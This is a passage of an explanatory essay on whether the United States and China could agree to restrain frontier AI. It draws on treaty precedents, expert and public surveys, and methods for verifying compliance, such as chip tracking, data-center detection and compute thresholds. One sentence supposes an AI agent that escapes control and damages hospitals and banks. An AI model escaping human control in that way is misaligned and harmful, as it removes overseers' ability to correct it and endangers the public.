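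Trump also has economic and political objections. He told Fox News that he would accept reasonable rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". In Shenzhen he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). That seems to rule out a global regulator, though he might still accept a deal with China alone.

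Amodei's September essay proposed slowing down AI development but also called for continued limits on China's access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected more to the terms than to slowing down. Asked about the essay, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He called for open and inclusive development and, in the published remarks, neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace.

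China's state-run Global Times was blunter, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. In The Tribune's *Chinese Media dubs Dario Amodeis call to slowdown AI development as hostile*, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang says that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead over it. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research in Shenzhen, adds that talk of a Chinese threat makes American AI companies look more strategically important and so raises their valuations.

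Xiang's objection is the stronger of the two, because a country has little reason to join an agreement that would keep it in second place, especially if it expects the leader to use that position against it. Amodei could reply that the chip limits give the United States enough of a lead to slow down safely, and give China something to bargain for. Nobody has tested this, because Washington has not offered to relax the limits in return for Chinese restraint, and instead tightened them again in the week of the Shenzhen summit.

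Both governments nevertheless have good reason to fear losing control of AI. An agent that escapes can damage its own country's hospitals and banks as easily as a rival's, and neither government gains if a terrorist group uses AI to build a biological weapon. Xi wants AI to stay under human control, and Trump concedes that it has "some bad elements". Even the Global Times editorial warned that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control". In Roussel and colleagues' model, a strong enough shared fear of this kind can sustain a joint pause.

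Both governments' statements and actions suggest that it is not yet that strong. The topics Bessent listed for the dialogue are dangers that either country can reduce without giving up its position in the race. He himself said that keeping humans involved in military operations has "nothing to do with competition". Agreements of that kind are easier to reach, but they don't change the companies' incentives.

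### What experts fear

Experts take the danger of the AI race seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts rated 24 risks for the following five years, including "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems.

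On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no new measures. The estimate fell to 7% if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity score.

A catastrophe in this study could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, or severe damage to something like democracy, so the 16.6% is not an estimate of the chance of human extinction. It is an average of opinions, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 21.6%. Many of the experts volunteered or were recruited through colleagues, and 79% were from Europe or North America. Each rated only the risks they knew about, and people who specialize in a danger may well overestimate it. When all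 the experts could name their three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics was not among the top five.

The fall from 16.6% to 7% doesn't show that experts expect a global agreement to succeed, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the measures vague and did not ask which ones would work. One expert may have imagined a few safety standards and another a treaty with inspections. The experts did assign the greatest responsibility for most risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

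AI researchers also disagree about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, according to a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them by Katja Grace and colleagues. Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Some respondents presumably think the benefits justify the risk, or that a slowdown would not reduce it.

### What the public would support

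In polls, most Americans say they are worried about AI. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll of about 4,400 adults, 61% agreed that AI poses risks to humanity. Roussel and colleagues cite this poll in support of a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, in which 64% opposed developing superintelligence until it is safe and controllable. The earlier poll is weak support because it took place more than two years before the survey, and because people can see a risk in something without wanting to stop it. The institute asked a more relevant question, but it campaigns for a prohibition.

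Somewhat smaller majorities also support slowing AI development. Roussel and colleagues report that about 60% of respondents supported the six-month pause proposed in 2023. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans a differently worded question that spring, 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it.

International rules are popular too. In early 2024, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation had more than 3,000 registered voters read arguments for and against several proposals. About three quarters then favored an international agency to regulate large AI projects, including majorities of both Republicans and Democrats. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 70% thought AI needed regulation and about three quarters expected international law to play a part. These surveys are better evidence of support for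 global rules than a poll about fear of AI, though an agency or a law could be much weaker than a slowdown.

Chinese opinion is harder to gauge. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country's population, and some respondents may have hesitated to criticize a technology their government promotes. The question also did not cover superintelligence or a treaty, and someone who likes a translation app may still want limits on autonomous agents. Even so, the result suggests that Chinese leaders face less public pressure to slow down than American leaders do.

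Most of these questions don't mention the policy's drawbacks, and support often falls when people learn about them. In a 2018 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, 57% of Americans said they would pay $1 a month to combat climate change, but only 23% would pay $40. A slowdown in AI could mean later medical advances, smaller pensions if technology shares fell, and the possibility that China would catch up. If pollsters described these drawbacks and the size of the danger, support might rise or fall a lot.

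Public support also depends on how an agreement is designed. In 2013, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve showed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States pairs of hypothetical climate treaties. People preferred treaties that cost less, had more member countries and included a small penalty for breaking the rules. If opinion on AI works the same way, voters might accept a slowdown that also bound China but reject one that bound only American companies.

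Even solid public support may have little effect on a government. A voter can favor a pause and still choose a candidate because of food prices, while a company with billions at stake will lobby on AI every week. Polls like these suggest that American leaders could sign a modest agreement without much public anger, but not that they would lose office for refusing.

### How far the agreements go

Of the four degrees of restraint, governments have come closest to agreeing on the easiest, a ban on a few dangerous uses. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described would fall into this category, but it would restrain armies rather than companies. The protocols on biological and cyber weapons could affect companies if governments required them to block such uses, but officials have not yet published any protocols.

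After the Seoul summit, the safety institutes of several countries, not including China, formed a network and began testing models together on a small scale. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods would bring China partly into this work. However, a government can share its methods without revealing its results, and no international agreement requires a company to pass a test before it releases a model. The plan endorsed by Finland's president and 32 other countries would go further, but it lacks American backing.

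No two governments have agreed to limit how fast AI improves AI, or to slow AI development in general. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Agreeing there on a definition of a reportable AI incident would be a modest result, but each government could then write the definition into national law and require its companies to report such incidents.

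## How treaties have worked on other industries

Governments have gone much further in other industries than in AI. They have banned profitable chemicals, set a minimum tax for multinational companies and sent inspectors into private factories. These are some of the better-known successes, but most treaties that researchers have measured achieved much less.

### What 224 studies found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews the quantitative research on treaties with more than two members. The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, as Mathieu Poirier, who worked on the review, explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* Only about 82 studies gave enough detail for a combined analysis, which covered 53 treaties. Because these studies measured outcomes as different as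 child labor and trade, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by a measure of its uncertainty.

Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what they were meant to. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effect on average. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was even associated with more child labor. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

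Outside trade and finance, the only design feature associated with better results was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. The team had planned the comparison by enforcement years earlier, in the protocol *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so the result is less likely to be a chance pattern noticed afterwards. The finding is bad news for the existing AI agreements, which rely almost entirely on transparency. Poirier told Nautilus that treaties among fewer than about five countries appeared to have more impact, which is more encouraging for a deal between the United States and China.

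These are correlations, and governments choose which treaties to join. Some may join only treaties that require what they already intended to do, and may accept penalties only in treaties they expect to keep. Political scientists argued about this in 2005 over an International Monetary Fund rule on currency restrictions, which belongs to finance, one of the fields where treaties seem to work best. Jana von Stein thought the rule mostly attracted countries that would have behaved the same way without it. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* replies that a treaty can attract willing countries and still constrain them once they join.

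The Z-statistic can also give a tiny effect measured precisely a higher score than a large one measured roughly, so the results are better evidence of whether treaties had an effect than of how big it was. The method works poorly for a treaty that nearly every country has joined, because few countries are left for comparison. It also leaves out two-country agreements, including the American and Soviet arms treaties that most resemble a possible deal with China. Case studies can fill some of these gaps, especially where a treaty had to change the behavior of competing companies.

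### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. These gases destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, 24 countries and the European Community agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to phase out CFCs by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones.

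Few companies made CFCs, and the American company DuPont alone supplied about a quarter of the world market. DuPont had resisted regulation for years, but CFCs brought in only a small part of its revenue, and it expected to sell the replacements. A rule that applied to every producer also meant that no rival could keep selling cheaper CFCs while DuPont invested in replacements.

The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed out. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993, and they extended the import ban to products such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could therefore lose both suppliers and customers. Barrett thought this kind of trade restriction could make joining worthwhile. Rich members also set up a fund that has paid poorer ones more than $4 billion to convert their factories.

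Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and its members have phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by around 2040.

Some companies still cheated. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 25% since 2012, although production was supposed to have ended. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell. Scientists could detect the cheating because CFCs escape into the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them, but it still took several years. An AI company that broke a limit on training would leave no similar trace in the air, and taking several years to detect the breach would be far too slow.

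CFCs also had substitutes. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, but a frontier developer has no harmless replacement for a more capable model, because its customers pay for capability. The Montreal Protocol is therefore a better precedent for banning a few dangerous uses of AI than for a general slowdown.

### The Basel rules

Banks face a problem similar to that of AI developers. A bank's capital is its owners' money, which absorbs losses. A bank with less capital can make more loans for every dollar its owners put in, so it can undercut a careful rival until the loans go bad. In the 1980s American banks complained that Japanese competitors were doing this.

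American and British regulators agreed on a shared standard for bank capital in January 1987. Banks from other countries wanted to do business in New York and London, which gave their governments a strong reason to negotiate. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from some rich countries, adopted a common minimum for international banks, which had to hold capital equal to 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. A $100 loan to a company counted in full and required $8 of capital, while a $100 home mortgage usually counted half and required $4.

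The 1988 Basel Accord set a minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets for international banks. The average ratio at major banks in the G10 countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. Some banks might have raised it anyway, since investors had also become warier after the debt crises of the 1980s. Many countries outside the Basel Committee also adopted the minimum.

The Basel rules have no legal force until a country writes them into its own law, and countries have done this unevenly. Japan won permission for its banks to count part of the unrealized gains on their shares as capital, which became a weakness when the stock market crashed. In 2014 the Basel Committee judged the EU's version of newer rules "materially non-compliant", but it could not penalize the EU. Britain postponed the latest reforms to January 2027 to see what the United States would do. Even with a common standard,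 regulators worry about making their own companies less competitive.

The Basel banking rules let large banks use their own models to estimate risk. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked banks to assess similar loans and found that differences between their models could move a 10% capital ratio up or down by as much as two percentage points. Lehman Brothers reported a ratio of about 11% days before it went bankrupt in September 2008. Under the EU's code of practice, AI companies likewise write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could comply while taking very different precautions.

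### The global minimum tax

Countries have long competed for companies by cutting corporate taxes. In 2021 more than 130 of them agreed that multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax wherever they operate.

Suppose a company makes a profit of $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. It pays $5 million there, which is $10 million less than the minimum. As GGI Global Alliance's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026) explains, the low-tax country can collect the difference itself with a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the parent company's home country can collect the money under the "income inclusion rule". If neither does, other countries where the company operates can do so under the "undertaxed profits rule". (The actual calculation excludes some income linked to staff and buildings.)

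This mechanism almost removes the reward for staying out. If a tax haven keeps its rate at 5%, another government takes the $10 million, so the company saves nothing and the haven does better to collect the money itself. More than 60 countries had put the tax into effect by August 2026. So far, each has judged for itself whether its laws follow the common rules, but other members will review those laws in future, according to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework* (2026).

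Then the United States objected to other countries taxing American companies. Mondaq's *How Reforms To Global Minimum Tax Standards Could Impact Dealmaking* reports that other governments negotiated under the threat of retaliatory American tariffs or taxes. The G7 gave way in June 2025, and in January 2026 more than 140 countries agreed to exempt groups with an American parent company from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the official reason was that existing American law already taxes these groups' profits adequately.

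American companies must still pay the domestic top-up taxes of the countries where they operate, according to EY (2026), and the United States generally taxes their foreign income at about 14% or more. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, consider the arrangement flawed but better than abandoning the tax. However, the tax was designed to stop leakage, and the exemption leaves a gap in the world's largest economy that gives companies a reason to have an American parent. The tax lawyers Armitage and Perez (2026), in *Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*, write that the exemption "allows and perhaps encourages" companies to locate in the United States.

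This agreement is probably the closest precedent for global AI regulation without American support. It survived and still raises money, but the United States, where many of the largest companies are based, won them exemptions from its strongest provisions.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical plants are hard to regulate because many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore sorts chemicals into three schedules, with the strictest limits on those that have few peaceful uses. Companies report to their national authority, which sends declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) reminds members that they must submit these declarations every year.

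The duty to report extends to some ordinary factories. A plant generally has to be declared if it made more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals in the previous year, or more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. The OPCW can then send inspectors. It planned 200 inspections of industry in 2025, down from 241 per year before the pandemic. Roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so at that rate inspectors would visit each one about once every 25 years on average, though they visit the most sensitive plants more often.

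American chemical companies helped the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention design inspections that would protect trade secrets. They also wanted the United States to join, because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members. The industry warned that it could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected the treaty. The Senate approved it in April 1997, days before it took effect. The prospect of trade restrictions helped bring in a great power by giving its companies a reason to lobby for the treaty.

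The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all the weapons they had declared, a total of 72,304 tonnes according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). Undeclared weapons are a harder problem. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, inspectors gained better access to Syria, and the OPCW (2025) said it had "no doubt" that the old authorities had continuously tried to mislead it. Any member can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

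The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no formal verification, and it did worse than the chemical weapons treaty, which has inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons program until defectors exposed it (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The United States later rejected a plan for verification, partly to protect companies' secrets. Frontier AI developers could raise the same objection, because an inspector who can see how a model works might pass valuable ideas to a rival. The chemical industry's experience suggests that companies can accept inspections if they help design them and would lose business without the treaty.

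### Banning only what others could detect

Negotiators can also leave out of a treaty whatever they can't check. In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted to ban nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections. Instruments could detect explosions in the air, but they could not reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The Americans asked for at least seven inspections a year, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. So the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

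Radioactive fallout dropped sharply after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but the arms race continued. About three quarters of the world's more than 2,000 nuclear tests took place underground, most of them after the treaty. France and China did not sign, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

An AI treaty could similarly limit very large training runs without restricting research on better algorithms. Such a limit might be worth having, particularly if the largest runs were the most dangerous. But developers would put more effort into whatever the treaty permitted, and better algorithms would let them reach the same capability with less computation.

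### Does AI meet the same conditions?

The four main cases have several things in common.

| Rule | Who has to comply | How others notice a breach | What a country loses by staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | A small number of chemical producers | Trade records and air samples | Trade in the chemicals and some products |
| Basel rules | International banks | Supervisors and published accounts | Easy access for its banks to foreign markets |
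| Global minimum tax | Multinationals with revenue of at least €750 million | Tax returns and accounts | Tax revenue, which other countries collect |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 5,000 plants open to inspection | Declarations and inspections | Trade in certain chemicals |

AI compares most favorably with these industries on the number of companies, since only a handful of developers are near the frontier, fewer than the firms under any of these rules. That number will probably not stay small if the treaty sets a permanent compute threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) explains that most proposals for a threshold include regular reviews because algorithms keep improving. The initial thresholds in the proposals it compares range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousand-fold difference.

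A large data center is hard to hide, but an inspector standing outside can't tell whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Before choosing what to ban, a treaty's drafters would need to know whether it is technically possible for inspectors to tell the difference from inside.

There is no AI treaty, so countries face no penalty for staying out of one. American controls on chips penalize China, but they do not encourage it to join a treaty, because Washington has not offered to lift them if it does.

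The benefits of complying depend on what the rule requires. A shared test could save companies money if passing it once let them sell in every member country. Wasil and colleagues note that the chemical and nuclear agencies also help their members with peaceful uses of the technology, and an AI agreement could share safe applications in the same way. A general slowdown would be much less attractive. Companies and customers would be worse off immediately, while nobody would be able to see its main benefit, which would be avoiding a disaster.

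Even a treaty that met all these conditions might fail. Four famous cases can't establish which features caused success, because they became famous partly by succeeding, and governments may have chosen those problems because they were easy. A better test would include treaties that had the same features and failed. One is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which five powers limited their battleships, which only a few countries could build and nobody could hide. All five saved money, but they put more effort into cruisers, which the treaty did not limit in number. Japan also resented a ratio that allowed it three battleships for every five American ones. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later. Chinese critics of Amodei's plan similarly object to an agreement that would keep their country in second place.

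### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes combining several of these tools. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries, not companies. A country would qualify if its laws met the standards and it enforced them. Members would ban imports of goods that contain, or were made with, AI from uncertified countries, and they could stop exporting specialized chips to those countries. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, says a few countries could start the scheme and rely on trade to draw in the rest. The proposal excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes.

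Similar systems already exist in aviation and finance. Britain bans every airline certified by Afghanistan's authorities, according to the Civil Aviation Authority (2025), so an Afghan airline can't escape the ban by improving only its own safety. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) assesses countries' anti-money-laundering laws. Its *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) explains that countries on its "grey list" have promised to fix weaknesses by agreed dates. Until then, banks may be more reluctant to do business there.

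Sanctions usually suffer from a collective action problem, since each country would like the others to bear the cost of cutting off trade. In *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, Harack (2024) describes a stronger version of the plan that would address this. To be certified, a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law. If it kept trading with an uncertified country, it would risk losing its own certificate and its trade with the other members, so governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

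The global minimum tax is a reason to doubt that a treaty could restrain large AI companies, because governments agreed to exempt American companies. Import bans would also be hard to apply to AI. Customs officers can identify a barrel of CFCs, but they can't tell whether an engineer used a chatbot from an uncertified country to design a car.

The organization would also have to decide whether different national laws meet the same standard. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that these laws address similar subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Among the 17 jurisdictions that define which models their rules cover, only the EU and South Korea do so by a property of the model itself. Most of the others use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Testing can't yet settle whether the laws meet the same standard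 either. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute warned in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. A certificate could still confirm that a country requires certain precautions and checks that its companies take them, much as an aviation authority does.

### Who could penalize a great power?

*High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (February 2026), the strictest list kept by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), names North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The FATF suspended Russia's membership after the invasion of Ukraine but did not put it on that list. Cutting off a small economy is much easier than cutting off one that many countries trade with.

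Wasil and colleagues explain that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, can't punish countries but reports violations to the United Nations Security Council. The council has imposed sanctions on Iran, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions, and Russia repeatedly used its veto to protect Syria. The council would not impose sanctions on the United States or China over AI, because either could veto them.

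Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that a great power would keep to an AI treaty mainly to protect its reputation, unless the members had a technical way to shut down one another's AI computing. Reputation may not be enough when a country thinks its security is at stake. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that in 2019 the United States withdrew from a treaty on medium-range missiles after accusing Russia of breaking it. Unrelated disputes can also damage a treaty. Russia stopped American inspections of its nuclear forces in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty that allowed them the following year, mainly citing Western support for Ukraine.

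Great powers have sometimes yielded to economic pressure. In the 1990s Russia could not meet its deadline for ending CFC production, so members of the Montreal Protocol restricted its exports of the chemicals and rich countries helped pay to close the factories. Japan accepted the Basel rules, and American chemical companies urged their government to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. But in each case the industry was small compared with the national economy, or the rule allowed it to keep growing. Trump values the AI industry in trillions of dollars, so losing a few hundred million in exports would not change his mind.

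Smaller countries have one source of leverage over the largest, which is the supply of advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. If the Dutch and Taiwanese governments refused to supply an uncertified country, its AI companies would soon struggle to expand. Neither government is likely to do this to the United States, because the Netherlands is a NATO ally and Taiwan depends on American weapons for its defense.

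The most credible penalty in an agreement between the United States and China would be for each to resume its own AI development if the other cheated. Neither would need the Security Council's permission to do so. Finke recommends letting a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data center took to build. He puts the American lead over China at around seven months. But a country that intended to cheat wouldn't give notice, so the threat to resume still depends on detecting cheating early.

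## Whether compliance could be checked

How hard it would be to detect cheating on an AI agreement depends on how much restraint the agreement requires, because that determines what inspectors have to observe.

Outsiders can partly check whether a company complies with a ban on a few dangerous uses. An inspector can put forbidden requests to a model and count how often it refuses. China already requires its developers to run similar tests. To find out whether the company blocks customers who repeatedly make such requests, the inspector needs access to its records. Shared testing before release is easier to check because releases are public. The inspector has to confirm that the company tested the same model it sells and reported the results honestly, and can repeat the tests if in doubt.

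A speed limit on AI that improves AI applies to work that customers never see. Inspectors would need to know which models a company has finished, when it finished them, and what its researchers and agents use them for. Checking a general slowdown would also require a fairly complete list of the large collections of AI chips in each country, since a government could otherwise continue development in an undeclared data center.

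### Following chips from the factory

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which very few companies can make. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the supply depends on TSMC, ASML and three makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). The paper describes a scheme in which inspectors at these companies' sites would register every new AI chip and track it through packaging and sale to a monitored data center. If a factory refused to let inspectors track its output, the treaty's members would halt its production. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because such factories are too large and complex.

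To check whether a chip is where it is registered, a trusted server can send it a coded question and time the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers from the server, since the signal has to go both ways. A slow reply proves little, because a poor connection can cause the same delay as distance. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install, but smugglers presumably would not install it.

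Inspectors can also visit data centers and check a random sample of the chips instead of every one. If 5% of the chips are missing or fake, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are, the sample has to be about 300 for the same chance.

Sampling works only if inspectors can recognize a fake. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included showing inspectors replicas of servers that had already left the country. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends testing whether the equipment runs. It rates ten methods that the US government, exporters or auditors could put in place within about a year.

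| Method | How it works | Maturity | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Inspectors visit and check the chips | Established | High |
| Remote video inspection | Inspectors view the data center by video | Fairly established | Medium |
| Response-time check | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | New | High |
| Random return request | The owner must send back selected chips at short notice | New | High |
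| Know-your-customer check | Sellers investigate who is buying | Established | Medium |
| Cloud audit | Auditors check how much computing power each customer gets | New | Medium |

The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's own judgment, and "new" means a method is not yet used in export enforcement. Two of the three new methods could make it much harder to move chips secretly, but none of the six would show what a chip is computing if it is where it should be.

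### Data centers that nobody has declared

A register of new chips would miss those already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. Most of that million are probably used for ordinary work, but a government could hide a serious project among them.

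Knowing who owns AI chips doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI's catalog of the largest data centers covers only 15% of the chips. For smaller sites, inspectors would rely heavily on satellite images and electricity records, which work less well the smaller the building is.

This table gives sizes in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The training times assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum.

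| Chips | Power | What an observer would notice | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 3 days | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A cooling plant too big for the building | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container | 8 years | 80 years |

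In one test, software that searched satellite images for data centers found every site above 10 megawatts (MW) in its sample and missed every smaller one. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. Small sites are also hard to identify from electricity records, because the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, compared with 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW, and cryptocurrency mines draw power in much the same steady way. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out that a government was hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

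Hinton's 2023 objection therefore applies to small projects but much less to the largest ones. A secret project would also need far more computing power than the final training run uses, because developers run many experiments first. It would need skilled people too, and any of them might reveal it.

### Telling training from ordinary use

Training a model and answering customers' questions both keep chips busy and use a lot of power. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because a model being trained this way spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers.

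*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates chip registers, site inspections, power monitoring and supply controls highly for use in a treaty because they resemble the methods of nuclear inspectors. The comparison is weakest for power monitoring, the counterpart to the environmental samples inspectors take at nuclear sites. Those samples can reveal highly enriched uranium, whereas an electricity meter shows only that chips are running.

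Inspectors inside a data center would have more evidence than outside observers. When many chips train one model from scratch, they constantly exchange large amounts of data, which network sensors could detect. A developer could also declare a training run and save copies of the model along the way. An inspector would pick two successive copies at random, repeat the training between them with the declared data, and check whether the result matched the second copy. This would expose many false declarations, but it requires access to some of a company's most valuable secrets and can't rule out a second, undeclared run.

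Engineers have proposed sealed devices that would do such checks and report only whether the company kept the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, found that states could eventually use several independent methods of this kind, but that many of the technologies had not yet been built or tested against determined attackers. In 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still described the solutions as unfinished. Features built into chips would also take years to spread, because older chips would stay in use.

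Until then, inspectors could require companies to keep all their AI chips in monitored buildings, and could cut the power to any chips whose work they could not confirm. This crude fallback uses existing technology, but it would also stop a lot of harmless and useful work.

### Why compute thresholds wear out

Laws sort models by training computation because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California and New York define frontier models as those above 10²⁶.

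On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations, many of them much less (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The figure includes the later stages of training (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*). Some of these models advanced the frontier, so a model can be among the best in the world and still fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic must still comply with the law if it has trained even one larger model, but the duties for each new frontier model would not apply to the smaller ones. The EU's lower threshold covers more of them, and the Commission can also designate a model below it.

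Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said people tend to overestimate how much computing the company's models need, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If informed outsiders misjudge this amount, a regulator needs the company's records to apply a compute threshold.

The computation needed for a given level of ability also keeps falling. Epoch AI estimates that it falls severalfold each year, perhaps tenfold or more, but calls its estimates extremely uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the annual drop at 16-fold to 60-fold, compared with about threefold in older research. MIRI, which favors an international halt to superintelligence development, measures how little computation developers need to match a level that others have already reached, which is easier than reaching it first.

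Suppose a developer needs 10²⁶ operations to produce some dangerous ability today. If that requirement falls threefold each year, it will drop to 10²⁵ in about two years. If it falls 16-fold each year, the same drop will take ten months, and at 60-fold, less than seven.

Lawmakers can lower a compute threshold as training costs fall, but inspectors then have to find smaller data centers. Four of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above a fixed number of operations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Satellites would probably miss a site with 1,000 chips, which could pass 10²⁴ operations in a month. The strictest proposal therefore gives the most protection against falling costs but is the hardest to verify.

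An operation can add more to a model's capability in one stage of training than in another. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained o1 to reason with less than 10% of the computation it had used to pretrain GPT-4o, yet o1 was far more capable. A law that only adds up operations would treat the two models as nearly the same.

### Measuring ability instead

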